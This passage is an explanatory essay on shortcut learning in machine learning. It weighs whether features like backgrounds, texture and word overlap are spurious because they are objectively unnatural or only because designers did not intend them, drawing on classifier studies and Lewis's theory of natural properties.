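# Whether spurious features are less natural or merely unintended

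## What shortcuts and spurious features are

In machine learning, a spurious feature is a property of the input that predicts the right answer in the training data but that researchers think a model should not rely on. A shortcut is a rule that does well on data like the training data but fails on tests where the designer's intended rule would succeed. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, trace the word "spurious" to statistics, where it describes a correlation that comes from chance or a shared cause rather than from one variable acting on the other. Machine-learning researchers use it more loosely. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) write in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that the field still lacks a single formal definition. Some researchers call a feature a shortcut because it fails when the data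 change, others because its link to the label is not causal, and others because tiny, deliberate changes to the input can disrupt it.

The standard example of a spurious feature is the background of an image. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows how a commercial image tagger labelled three photographs of cows. It recognised the cow on an alpine pasture, missed the one on a beach, and identified the third, also by the sea, only as a "mammal". Backgrounds still affect current models. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) reports that accuracy fell steadily in all 35 models tested as the background grew less related to the object.

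Another example is texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, showed a standard network a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, and the network labelled it an elephant. Researchers still disagree about how much such networks depend on texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, hold that they rely mainly on local shape, while Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, concluded that the five networks they compared rely more on texture.

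The usual example in language is word overlap. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested models that judge whether one sentence entails another, meaning that if the first is true, the second must be too. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not, even though it contains the same words. The models mostly answered "entails" in both sorts of case.

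Grass, elephant skin and shared words are real properties, and each predicts the label. So it is not obvious whether calling them spurious means that they are defective or only that the designer wanted the model to use something else. Understanding why this question is hard requires knowing how a model learns its rule.

### How a classifier comes by its rule

A classifier is a program that gives each input one of a fixed set of labels, using a rule learned from examples rather than written by its designers. The designers collect labelled examples and choose the form of a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at random values. The function produces a guess for each example, a loss function measures how far the guess is from the example's label, and an optimiser adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. After enough rounds, the guesses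 mostly match the labels. The learned rule is the way the finished function sorts inputs, including inputs that were not among the examples.

The designer of a cow classifier wants it to recognise cows in any weather and on any ground. But the optimiser uses only pictures and labels, and Bell and Wang point out that infinitely many functions fit a given training set perfectly.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a very small example of this in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*. They further trained a language model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, on 200 problems, each consisting of two numbers and an answer. The first number was always two below the answer and the second two above it, as in 3 and 7 with the answer 5. "Add two to the first" and "subtract two from the second" therefore both fit every problem. On the pair 17 and 5, the rules give different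 answers, 19 and 3.

After ordinary training, the model followed the first-number rule on 65.3% of such test problems and the second-number rule on 34.7%. Either figure could be its accuracy, depending on which rule the researchers intended. The examples did not show which number should count, so the researchers supplied that information by changing the training objective. They rewarded correct answers that followed a sentence naming the number that counts and penalised correct answers that followed a sentence naming the other. Agreement with the chosen rule then rose above 96%, whichever number they chose.

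Something other than those 200 problems had led the model to favour the first number. Inductive bias is the general term for everything apart from the data that leads a learner to one rule rather than another when both fit the data. It includes the architecture (the form of the function), the loss function and the way the optimiser moves through the possible parameter values. If the model has been trained before, as this one had, it also includes whatever that training left in the parameters. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), a much-cited survey, uses the term more broadly to include the training data. The narrower sense is more useful here because it lets us hold the data fixed and ask what else makes a difference.

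Designers usually check a learned rule by shuffling all the examples, training on one part and testing on the rest. Both parts then come from the same distribution, meaning that the same process produces them with the same frequencies. Researchers call this an i.i.d. test, for "independent and identically distributed". It will catch a model that has only memorised its training examples, but not one that identifies cows by the grass they stand on, because the cows in the test pictures stand on grass too.

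Detecting a shortcut requires a distribution shift, meaning test data whose statistics differ from those of the training data. Tests on such data are called "out-of-distribution" tests. One way to get the data is from another environment, a setting with its own statistics, such as a different region or hospital. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia well on X-rays from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token visible in the image, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

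### Stars, moons and four groups of rules

The same survey contains a toy experiment that makes the pieces easy to see. The researchers drew 4,000 training pictures, half with a star and half with a moon, on a canvas 200 pixels square. Stars appeared only in the top right or bottom left quarter, moons only in the top left or bottom right. A small fully connected network, in which every pixel has its own weight into every unit of the first layer, reached 100% accuracy on these pictures. On 2,000 new ones with stars and moons placed anywhere, it scored 51.0%, about what guessing would give. It had learned position and not shape. (The position rule is not even very simple to state. Neither the height of the figure nor its side predicts the label; only the two together do.)

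A convolutional network trained on the same 4,000 pictures scored 100% on both sets. Such a network applies the same small filters to every part of the picture, and this one then averaged the results over all positions, which discards most of the information about where a figure stood. Since the training examples were identical, the difference between the two learned rules is due to inductive bias.

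Geirhos and colleagues use the task to classify decision rules. They start with all possible rules, keep those that solve the training data, then those that also pass an i.i.d. test, and finally the intended rule, which also works out of distribution. The table shows what each step removes and what remains at the end.

| Kind of rule | Training data | i.i.d. test | Out-of-distribution test | Example with stars and moons |
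|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-solution | fails | fails | fails | "Star" wherever there is a white pixel; both figures have them |
| Overfitting rule | passes | fails | fails | Recall of each training picture, one by one |
| Shortcut | passes | passes | fails | Position; or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller |
| Intended rule | passes | passes | passes | Shape |

Counting errors is enough to identify non-solutions and overfitting rules. To separate a shortcut from the intended rule, somebody also has to choose a shifted test and decide how to label it. For example, the same picture of a star in the top left corner could be labeled a star based on its shape, in which case the position rule gets it wrong, or a moon based on its position, in which case the shape rule does.

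Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge in their survey that the choice of intended rule is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", though they add that people often have clear expectations. They also require a good out-of-distribution test to have a well-defined intended solution, so someone must decide which rule is intended before designing a test that exposes a shortcut.

### Three answers

Spuriousness might still be an objective defect. On this view, some features are worse than others regardless of who uses them or why, and people's clear expectations about stars and moons reflect that difference. If so, a sufficiently good learner might avoid spurious features without anyone telling it what they wanted.

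The opposite answer is that "spurious" only means unintended. Bell and Wang, who reviewed how several hundred machine-learning papers use the word, come close to this view. They conclude that whether a correlation is spurious rarely depends on a property of the data and more often depends on what the developer or user expects.

An intermediate position is that once someone has chosen a task and a range of environments, there is a fact about which features will keep predicting the label across that range, and the person who chose them can be wrong about it. The range has to be specified because, for any link between a feature and a label, one can describe a distribution in which the link breaks. As Bell and Wang observe, requiring links to hold in every distribution would therefore make every correlation spurious.

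*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) contains a formal definition of this relative sort. It divides the input into a core part and a spurious part and compares training with deployment, the conditions in which people will actually use the model. In terms of probabilities:

- in training, P(label | core, spurious) ≠ P(label | core);
- in deployment, P(label | core, spurious) = P(label | core).

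Under this definition, the spurious part adds information about the label, beyond what the core part provides, during training but not afterwards. Given the two distributions and the division of the input, whether this holds doesn't depend on what anyone wants. The definition suits noisy problems, where the core part leaves some doubt that another feature can reduce. It does not fit the stars and moons example, because shape alone determines every training label there. Position therefore adds nothing even in training, and so does not count as spurious. A definition that covered both cases would have to consider only whether the feature predicts the label on its own. Position does so in the training pictures, but stops when the figures can appear anywhere.

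### Feature, link and learned rule

Someone who calls a shortcut unnatural may be objecting to the feature, to its link to the label, or to the learned rule. The example of grass and cows shows how one of these objections can hold without the others.

The feature here is grass, an ordinary kind of thing that botanists study and farmers sow. The tagger that Beery and colleagues tried correctly labelled the alpine photograph "grass" and "pasture" as well as "cow". A designer who wanted to find pastures in photographs would want the model to rely on grass, and would worry if it relied on cows instead. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes the same reversal for a model that must tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background is spurious if the designer wants the model to use the bird's own characteristics, but if the designer wants it to use habitat,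 the background is relevant and the bird's characteristics are spurious.

Cows usually stand on grass because they eat it, but the strength of this correlation depends on where farmers keep cattle, and it doesn't hold on a beach. In a training set, it also depends on where photographers go. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* separates world-induced correlations, which exist before anyone collects data, from sampling-induced ones, which data collection creates, as would happen if only the waterbird pictures carried a photographer's signature. The correlation between cows and grass is presumably partly world-induced and partly sampling-induced. It can accurately describe frequencies in one environment and still be a poor guide in the next.

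A model that learned the rule of answering "cow" wherever it found grass would label an empty meadow a cow and miss a cow on the beach. The rule would sort pictures by grass perfectly but would be a bad way to find cows. Real classifiers are seldom this crude. Bersch and colleagues found that models rely mainly on the object and gain some accuracy from a natural background, which suggests a rule that mixes the two. Such a rule might pick out things that look roughly like a cow and stand on grass, together with things that look very much like a cow and stand elsewhere. No biologist or farmer has a use for this odd class, so a learned rule can be unnatural even when every property it uses is ordinary.

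A feature can also be linked to the label without any model relying on it. In the stars-and-moons pictures, position matched the label perfectly, but the convolutional network did not use it. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on shortcuts in text classifiers, distinguishes the attributes that correlate with a label in the training data from the possibly smaller set that the trained model exploits. Under its formula, an attribute is spuriously correlated with a label whenever the probability of the label given the attribute differs from the label's overall probability. Shape and position both meet this condition, as do a cow's horns and the grass. The formula therefore picks out features linked to the label, and whoever lists the attributes to examine judges which of them are spurious.

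## Spurious as "not what the designer intended"

The argument that "spurious" means no more than "unintended" turns on what happens when a designer changes the task:

1. A spurious feature is a real property of the input.
2. It predicts the label in the training data.
3. When the designer changes the task, the same feature in the same data can stop being a fault and become what the model should use.
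4. So neither the feature nor the data makes it spurious. The designer's choice of task does.

Grass behind a cow satisfies the first two premises, and it can predict "cow" as well as horns do. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that a spurious correlation can be perfect.

The third premise rests on cases like the bird classifier. Suppose every waterbird in the training set is on water and every landbird is on land. Sorting by the birds' own characteristics and sorting by habitat would then use the same pictures and labels, so the same training run could be used for either task. Yet the background is spurious for the first task but relevant to the second. The definition in *Navigating Shortcuts* allows for this. Someone first lists the features relevant to solving the task "in the intended way", and any correlation between the label and a feature not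 on the list is spurious. The conclusion follows immediately from that definition.

Without the definition, the argument has a gap, because something other than the data or the designer's wishes may settle whether a feature is spurious. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), which covers features that predict judgements of quality, agrees that no statistic computed from the text, the feature and the label can settle this. But it calls a feature spurious when its link to the label runs through something other than quality, such as how the texts were selected. Long essays might get high ratings because careful writers write more, or because the journal that supplied the best essays had a higher word limit. Both explanations could produce the same table of lengths and ratings. Telling them apart requires finding out where the essays came from, which doesn't depend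 on what the designer wanted.

A defender of the intent view can reply that those wishes are relevant to the purpose of the ratings. Someone trying to predict which essays came from that journal would have good reason to use length.

### What researchers object to

If "spurious" means "unintended", researchers' reasons for using the word should vary with what they want from their models. The best evidence on this is a survey by Bell and Wang, who searched for papers that mention spurious correlations, spurious features or shortcuts. They read 65 of these closely, classified the justifications given for the word, and applied that classification to another 222. Four justifications covered nearly all of the 287 papers that gave one. The table applies each to the X-ray classifier that identified hospitals by a metal token. The shares add up to more than 100% because one paper could give several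 justifications.

| Justification | Objection to the metal token | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisability | It will not predict pneumonia at other hospitals | 126 | 44% |
| Relevance | It has nothing to do with diagnosing pneumonia | 104 | 36% |
| Harmfulness | Relying on it could lead to patients being misdiagnosed | 80 | 28% |
| Human-likeness | A physician would not use it | 53 | 18% |
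| Explicit causal definition | It does not cause pneumonia | 12 | 4% |

All these objections apply to the token, but in other cases only some of them do. The moon's phase affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night. Brightness has no effect on the tides, so the correlation between them is spurious in the statistical sense. But the correlation is stable, and Bell and Wang note that a model could use brightness to predict tides reasonably well. The objection that spurious features don't generalise therefore doesn't apply here.

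In detecting online abuse, a correlation can be objectionable even if it is stable. Abusive posts often target minority groups, so a post that mentions such a group is more likely to be abusive. A filter that relied on this correlation would also remove harmless posts in which people describe themselves as gay or lesbian. Researchers who object to the filter do so because of its effect on those people, whether or not the correlation lasts.

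Bell and Wang question relevance, the justification that sounds most like a fact about the input. Their example is a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures that researchers use to train image classifiers. It shows a person holding up a tench, a freshwater fish, and is labelled "tench". ImageNet's thousand categories include "sturgeon" and "scuba diver" but not "angler" or "person". Only the fish is relevant to a classifier that must choose among these categories, but the angler matters at least as much to someone describing the photograph. What counts as background here therefore depends on which categories somebody chose.

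This is good evidence that researchers use the word "spurious" in several ways. It is weaker evidence that spuriousness depends only on their expectations, because people can give different reasons for a judgement that has one underlying basis. Researchers can also be wrong about generalisability, the most common justification. They may expect a link to hold in the next city and find that it does not. Bell and Wang answer that papers rarely say where a link has to hold. A "natural" change of conditions could mean a different city or a different continent, and a link might survive one and not the other. The researcher chooses between city and continent, but that choice does not affect whether the link holds there.

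### The case against texture

Texture is a harder case than background because it belongs to the object. An elephant's skin is as much a part of the elephant as its outline, so if it is wrong for a classifier to rely on skin texture, that can't be because the texture lies outside the elephant.

The picture of a cat with elephant skin comes from an experiment by Geirhos and colleagues that tested whether people and neural networks classify images by shape or by texture. They took 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures in 16 everyday categories, such as cat, clock and truck. They then used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images in which outline and texture belonged to different categories. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and clicked on one of 16 icons to choose a category.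 Four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet classified the same images.

Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The networks chose it much less often: 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. The researchers collected 48,560 responses from 97 people across this and eight related experiments.

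Participants were told that there was "no right or wrong answer", so by the experiment's own standard "elephant" was no more mistaken than "cat". The experiment measured how networks differ from people, and the criticism of networks came from that comparison. In their later survey of shortcut learning, Geirhos and colleagues write that a rule based only on texture fails to capture object recognition "as it is understood for human vision". In Bell and Wang's scheme, this is an appeal to human-likeness.

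The researchers also had practical reasons to prefer shape. They trained a new ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which every photograph had the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless as a guide to the label. Its share of shape answers was 81%, against 22% for the ordinary network, and it coped better with almost every kind of image distortion they tried. Texture was still worth using for ordinary photographs, however, since the new network was right on 60.2% of them, against 76.1% for the ordinary network. Training on both sets of pictures and then fine-tuning on the photographs brought accuracy to 76.7%.

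#### Whether the networks relied on texture at all

Burgert and colleagues criticised the design of the cue-conflict experiment. Style transfer carried over colours and fragments of outline along with the texture, so a "texture" answer might have been a response to any of them. The texture filled the background as well as the object, so it covered more of the image than the shape did. The icons that people clicked were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

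Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found further problems. They asked 88 people to name the shape or the texture in such images. Agreement between the answers was 0.73 for shapes and only 0.29 for textures, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers also object to scoring a network by its ratio of shape to texture answers, because a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

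Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict between cues with a test that weakens one kind of information at a time and measures how much accuracy remains. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up smaller parts. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by turning the picture grey. Twenty people took part, choosing from written category names instead of icons. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy that each viewer kept.

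| Viewer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP, trained on images with text | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without fine texture but only 28% when shuffling disrupted local shape. People also did worst on the shuffled images, but they kept 76%. On this evidence, the old view that people use shape and networks use texture is too simple, and better training removes much of the difference.

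The comparison depends on whether shuffling and smoothing do equal damage, and Jiang and colleagues argue that they may not. A large drop in accuracy can mean that a network relied heavily on shape, or only that shuffling destroyed more of what distinguishes a cat from a dog. They estimated the damage separately by measuring how far apart the categories remained on a fixed set of hand-designed image measurements. They also replaced shuffling with a smooth distortion, because shuffling creates artificial edges. At similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy to blur than to distortion, which suggests that they relied more on texture. This result depends on the measurements chosen to estimate damage, so it doesn't settle the dispute. Jiang and colleagues add that a conflict test measures which cue a network follows when the cues disagree, while a suppression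 test measures how much ordinary recognition depends on each cue.

These disagreements are about how networks classify images, not what anyone intended. Researchers who would all label an image of a cat with elephant skin "cat" still disagree about how networks classify it, and further experiments can settle that. Intent matters only when someone calls the use of texture a mistake.

#### Tasks for which texture is the right feature

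Burgert and colleagues ran the same tests on ResNet-50 networks trained for other tasks. For satellite and aerial images, weakening texture reduced accuracy much more than it did for everyday photographs. The researchers suggest that patterns define many of the categories in these images, such as fields and residential areas, better than outlines do. Medical networks relied more on colour, as one would expect for images of skin or stained tissue, except with chest X-rays, which are already grey.

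The designer of a land-use classifier needs texture, the feature that Geirhos and colleagues wanted their networks to rely on less. The task-change argument predicts this, but here the images and labels change along with the task, which they need not do for waterbirds. Once a designer has decided to separate farmland from housing, texture is useful because of how the two look from above. A designer who preferred outlines to texture would get a worse classifier. So these results show that the value of a feature depends on the task, but not that it depends on anyone's wishes once the task is fixed.

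The same thing happens within ImageNet, which has many breeds of dog among its categories. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that a model may need texture to separate breeds of similar shape. They trained networks on pictures with altered colours, blur and noise, and cropped the pictures less severely than usual because a tight crop can cut off the outline. The strongest version of this treatment raised the share of shape answers on the cue-conflict images from 19.5% to 62.2%. Accuracy on hand-drawn sketches rose from 22.4% to 30.5%, while accuracy on ImageNet itself fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. *Robust Contrastive Learning Using Negative Samples with Diminished Semantics* (2021) found that relying more on shape mainly hurt performance on fine distinctions between similar categories. It therefore makes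 sense to discourage the use of texture in a model meant to sort drawings, but not in one meant to sort terriers.

These networks also don't seem bound to rely on texture. Hermann and colleagues trained networks on pictures of a large letter made out of small copies of another letter, some to name the large letter and others to name the small one. The networks learned the large letter, which stands for shape, at least as accurately as the small one. The researchers concluded that the preference for texture comes mostly from training on ImageNet. If that is right, the reliance on texture that designers complain about is partly a result of the pictures and cropping methods they chose.

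### When unintended rules work and intended ones fail

If "spurious" simply meant "unintended", every unintended feature would be spurious and no intended feature would be. There are difficulties in both directions.

An unintended rule can work better than the intended one. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) describes an experiment in which people and networks learned to classify unfamiliar objects whose texture predicted the category better than their shape did. People still relied on shape, but the networks did not. A designer with ordinary human expectations might well have intended the shape rule, which would make the texture rule unintended but more accurate. It seems wrong to call texture spurious here merely because the designer had not thought of it.

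The defender can answer by separating what a designer wants to achieve from how the designer expects the model to achieve it. The designer wanted correct answers and expected the model to get them by using shape. Most designers would accept texture if they learned that it worked better, and their goal would stay the same. Geirhos and colleagues make a similar point in their survey, noting that matching the human rule is not always the intention, since in medicine the aim may be to do better than people. On this version of the view, a feature is spurious if the designer would still reject it after learning how well it works.

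That resolves the example, but it makes the designer's verdict depend on how the rule performs, which the designer has to find out. The expectations a person actually held before any test no longer determine that verdict.

The opposite case is an intended rule that fails in new conditions. Suppose the developers of the X-ray classifier had wanted it to take each hospital's pneumonia rate into account. This would be reasonable, because a doctor's diagnosis also depends on how common a disease is among their patients. The developers therefore deliberately leave the metal tokens in the images so that the model can tell the hospitals apart. The model then fails at new hospitals just as the real classifier did, even though it uses the tokens as its developers intended.

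One reply is that this is a bad plan and needs no other name. A bridge can collapse because the engineer's design was wrong or because the builder ignored the design, and it may be useful to have separate words for the two. But an engineer repairing the X-ray classifier would do much the same thing whether the design was wrong or the classifier departed from it, which is to stop it from relying on the token. If "spurious" covers only one of these cases, it leaves out most of what the engineer needs to know.

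The defender could also say that the developers really intended to detect pneumonia wherever they installed the model, and that the token conflicts with this. This is plausible and has the same consequence as before. The developers were wrong about whether the token serves that purpose, so a feature can be spurious even if they deliberately included it.

This case doesn't arise in the survey by Geirhos and colleagues, because the survey describes the intended rule as one that passes out-of-distribution tests. That reasonably describes what a designer hopes for, but not every rule a designer has in mind passes those tests.

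### How definite a designer's intentions are

Intent can serve as a standard only if designers' intentions are definite enough to separate acceptable rules from unacceptable ones. Bell and Wang doubt that anyone could state the intended rule for a task such as recognising cows. If designers could write the rule down, they would have little need for machine learning. A designer knows that the model should answer "cow" for cows but cannot fully explain how it should recognise them.

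The defender doesn't need a complete rule, though, only a designer with firm opinions about some cases. Anyone who asks for a cow classifier wants it to recognise a cow on a beach and not to detect one in an empty meadow. These two opinions exclude a rule based on grass alone, even if they are consistent with countless other rules.

Some evidence suggests that people agree about cases like these. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched ImageNet for objects that appear alongside a category and affect how a network classifies it, such as the feeder in many photographs of hummingbirds. One researcher looked at images of the patterns that most strongly affected each category and marked 337 as spurious because they mainly showed some other object. A second person checked them all and agreed on 322 of them, about 96%.

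This high figure should be read with caution because the second person reviewed only what the first had marked, so it doesn't measure agreement about features the first had passed over. The labellers were also following instructions to look for an object that does not belong to the category, which is close to the assumption that Bell and Wang question with the tench photograph. Two people can agree that a feeder is not part of a hummingbird but disagree about whether a classifier should use it.

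Neuhaus and colleagues do not object to every use of the feeder, noting that people also use context to become more confident of what they see. They call a spurious feature "harmful" only if it can produce the answer by itself. Four networks labelled pictures of feeders as hummingbirds when no hummingbird was present, including some pictures where the only animals were bees. Anyone who knows what "hummingbird" means can tell that this is an error without knowing more about the designer's plans, because the intention here is as definite as the word's meaning.

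People's intentions give less guidance about texture. Dataset designers probably never considered how a classifier should label a cat with elephant skin, and no such animal existed for the label "cat" to cover or exclude. When Kim and colleagues let networks choose from all of ImageNet's categories, convolutional networks named the shape in 4% of the cue-conflict images, the texture in 21%, and something else in the rest. One can decide afterwards that "cat" was the intended answer, but the networks' answers surprised researchers because of the researchers' own habits of seeing, not because of that intention.

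It is also unclear whose intention should count. The person who took the tench photograph wanted to record a catch, the makers of ImageNet wanted a picture of a fish, and somebody who uses the finished model may want to find anglers. The defender can accept this and say that the angler is spurious for one person and not for another. On that view, which is consistent, it is pointless to ask whether a feature is spurious without saying for whom, and two people who give different answers may not be disagreeing.

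### Why shortcuts fail so regularly

Classifiers that use backgrounds, hospital markings or overlapping words do badly when conditions change, and this happens so often that researchers now look for it. If these features had nothing in common except that designers did not intend them, the pattern would need explaining, because being unintended does not ordinarily make something unreliable.

Part of the answer is that researchers tend to see the failures. Bell and Wang observe that researchers usually investigate spurious correlations only after a model has done badly on a test. An unintended rule that works everywhere would give them no reason to look. In their survey, Geirhos and colleagues even recommend out-of-distribution tests that most current models struggle with, because they consider easy tests uninteresting. This is sensible advice for improving models, but the resulting examples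 cannot be used to estimate how often unintended rules fail.

How researchers mark the tests also matters, because they take the correct answers from the intended rule. The survey describes rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by the colours of its walls. Rats see colour poorly, and these rats were actually smelling the paint. Once the experimenters controlled for the smell, the rats could no longer find their way. This was a failure because the experimenters were studying colour vision. If they had wanted to know whether rats could learn a route through a painted maze, smell would have been a good method. The same is true of the language model that could add two or subtract two.

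Geirhos and colleagues make a related point about networks that label abstract patterns as guitars with high confidence. Such a network does generalise beyond its training pictures, since it applies what it has learned to images unlike any it has seen, but it doesn't generalise in the way people wanted. A defender of the intent view can argue that the same is true of shortcuts in general, because every learned rule extends to new cases in some way and people call the extensions they dislike "failures".

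This works well for mazes and number puzzles but much less well for the X-ray classifier. The new hospitals were other places where people have chest X-rays, not a test designed to separate the token from the disease. Whether a patient had pneumonia did not depend on how the developers wanted a computer to detect it. The intent view explains why the developers cared about pneumonia and about other hospitals, but not why the token stopped predicting the disease there, or why signs of disease in the lungs would be expected to do better.

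The same gap appears when we ask why learned rules so often differ from intended ones. In their survey, Geirhos and colleagues point to discriminative training, in which a network learns only to tell categories apart and may use any feature that suffices. It need not learn what a typical cat looks like as a whole. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that generative models, which do learn to represent the images themselves, rely much more on shape in the cue-conflict test than traditional convolutional networks do. That fits the explanation, though generative models also differ from the older networks in other ways. If the explanation is correct, the training method is a cause of the mismatch, and the designer's intentions only define what counts as a mismatch.

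A defender can concede all this and still hold that intent comes first. No rule works in every possible set of conditions, so somebody must say which conditions matter. The metal token would also be a fine feature for a model meant to sort scans by hospital. But the defender has to give up the claim that intent alone determines whether a feature is spurious. Developers who want to diagnose pneumonia at new hospitals have chosen the task and the places, but they can't make the token a good guide there by intending the model to use it.

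## Naturalness as a ranking of properties

If intent alone does not make a feature spurious, perhaps some properties are worse than others for classifying things, whoever does the classifying. The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known theory of this kind in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He argued that properties differ in how "natural" they are, and that this difference helps to explain similarity, laws of nature and meaning. If spurious features ranked low in naturalness and intended ones ranked high, being spurious would be an objective defect.

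### What Lewis meant by "natural"

For Lewis, any class of things, actual or merely possible, is a property. Being a cow is a property, and so is being either a cow, a teapot or the planet Neptune. On this view, any two things share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, so counting shared properties can't show that two cows are more alike than a cow and a teapot.

Lewis explains resemblance by picking out a small minority of properties as natural. Things that share these properties resemble each other, and the properties also bear on what things can cause. A few are perfectly natural, and Lewis expects physics to discover them. The usual candidates include the mass and charge of particles. Others are natural to a lesser degree. Being metallic, for instance, may not be perfectly natural, but every metallic thing has one or another of a close-knit family of more basic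 properties.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* suggests that "arbitrary" is a better opposite of "natural" in this sense than "artificial". It gives the example of being electrically charged, which is more natural than being electrically charged and not part of a fish. Green is likewise more natural than "grue", an invented colour that combines green before some date with blue after it. Those who use the notion hold that the ranking does not depend on anyone's interests and would be the same if intelligent life had never existed. Some critics reply that the ranking merely projects human concerns onto the world.

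Lewis thought his theory of laws needed the ranking. On this theory, the laws of nature are the regularities in whichever summary of all the facts best balances simplicity and informativeness. But without limits on vocabulary, anyone could produce a perfect summary by inventing a predicate, F, that applies to all and only the things in worlds that fit a complete description of ours. The single axiom "Everything is F" would be very simple and imply every truth, so every regularity would count as a law. Lewis prevents this by requiring the axioms to use only words for perfectly natural properties.

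He also uses naturalness to explain what gives thoughts and words their content. Someone who has seen many green emeralds thinks that emeralds are green, not grue, although both beliefs fit what they have seen and done. Many philosophers also expect natural properties to support induction, the step from observed cases to unobserved ones. This role in induction would matter most for shortcuts, which fail when a model is given new cases.

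### Counting the length of a definition

A ranking needs a way to compare properties that are not perfectly natural. Lewis later proposed that one property is more natural than another if it has a shorter and less complex definition in terms of perfectly natural properties. Suppose that being charged (C) and being adjacent (A) are perfectly natural. Two other properties then have these definitions:

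- x is next to something charged: ∃y (Axy ∧ Cy);
- x is next to an uncharged thing that is next to something charged: ∃y (Axy ∧ ¬Cy ∧ ∃z (Ayz ∧ Cz)).

Being next to something charged has the shorter definition, so it is more natural. The measure need not be a plain count of symbols. Dorr and Hawthorne say in *Naturalness* that it could penalise "or" more than "and". It could also count the states of the smallest Turing machine (an idealised computer) that prints the definition, in which case a long but regular definition might score well.

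This gives no usable answer for cows and grassland. Nobody has defined either in the terms of physics, and both definitions would have to explain what an organism is and how organisms descend from one another before the definitions began to differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports a worry, raised by the philosopher Theodore Sider in 1995, that many ordinary properties may have only infinite definitions in such terms and would then all count as equally natural.

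An image classifier receives a set of colour values for each pixel. A program can use these values to check whether the lower half of a picture is mostly green in about one line of code, but nobody can write a comparably short test for a cow. The check for green is a crude test for grassland and would also accept a picture of a snooker table, but it would pick out many photographs of cows.

Texture probably also has a shorter definition than shape in most of the cases that matter here, though a circle is easier to define than elephant skin. A program can detect elephant skin by applying the same small test to every patch of the picture and averaging the results. To detect an elephant's outline, it must relate points that are far apart and allow for different poses and viewpoints. Texture may also have a shorter description in physical terms, because one could describe a patch of skin and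 add that the rest is much the same, whereas an outline mostly does not repeat.

The short test for green shows that the choice of starting vocabulary can affect a ranking more than the properties themselves do. It does not show that grassland ranks above cows on Lewis's scale, because his measure starts from physics rather than pixels.

In *On Gomez Sanchez on naturalness and laws*, Schwarz calls measuring naturalness by definition length "a terrible idea". It would make red much less natural than a contrived property such as having negative unit charge or a mass of one kilogram unless something with positive unit charge is less than ten metres away. The contrived property can be defined in a few terms from physics, while a definition of red would have to cover complicated facts about surfaces and light. If the measure misranks red, we have little reason to trust how it ranks the property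 of being a cow.

Starting from the vocabulary of biology might work better. Schwarz discusses a proposal of this sort by Gómez Sánchez (2023), which builds the vocabulary in stages. The first stage is the best summary of the world in roughly physical terms. The predicates in its laws become the starting vocabulary for the next summary, and so on, until the process reaches the laws of sciences such as genetics. A property counts as natural if it appears in the laws at any stage.

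Schwarz objects that the process may never get past its first stage, because if the first summary uses only fundamental predicates, the next stage starts from the same vocabulary and produces the same laws. The process may also let in contrived properties. Suppose two laws at some stage are "All ravens are black" and "All cherries are red", and we call anything that is a cherry or a raven a "chaven" and call red cherries and black ravens "reck". Then "All chavens are reck" replaces two laws with one, and both new words have short definitions, but nobody thinks chavens are a natural kind of thing.

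### Word overlap and entailment

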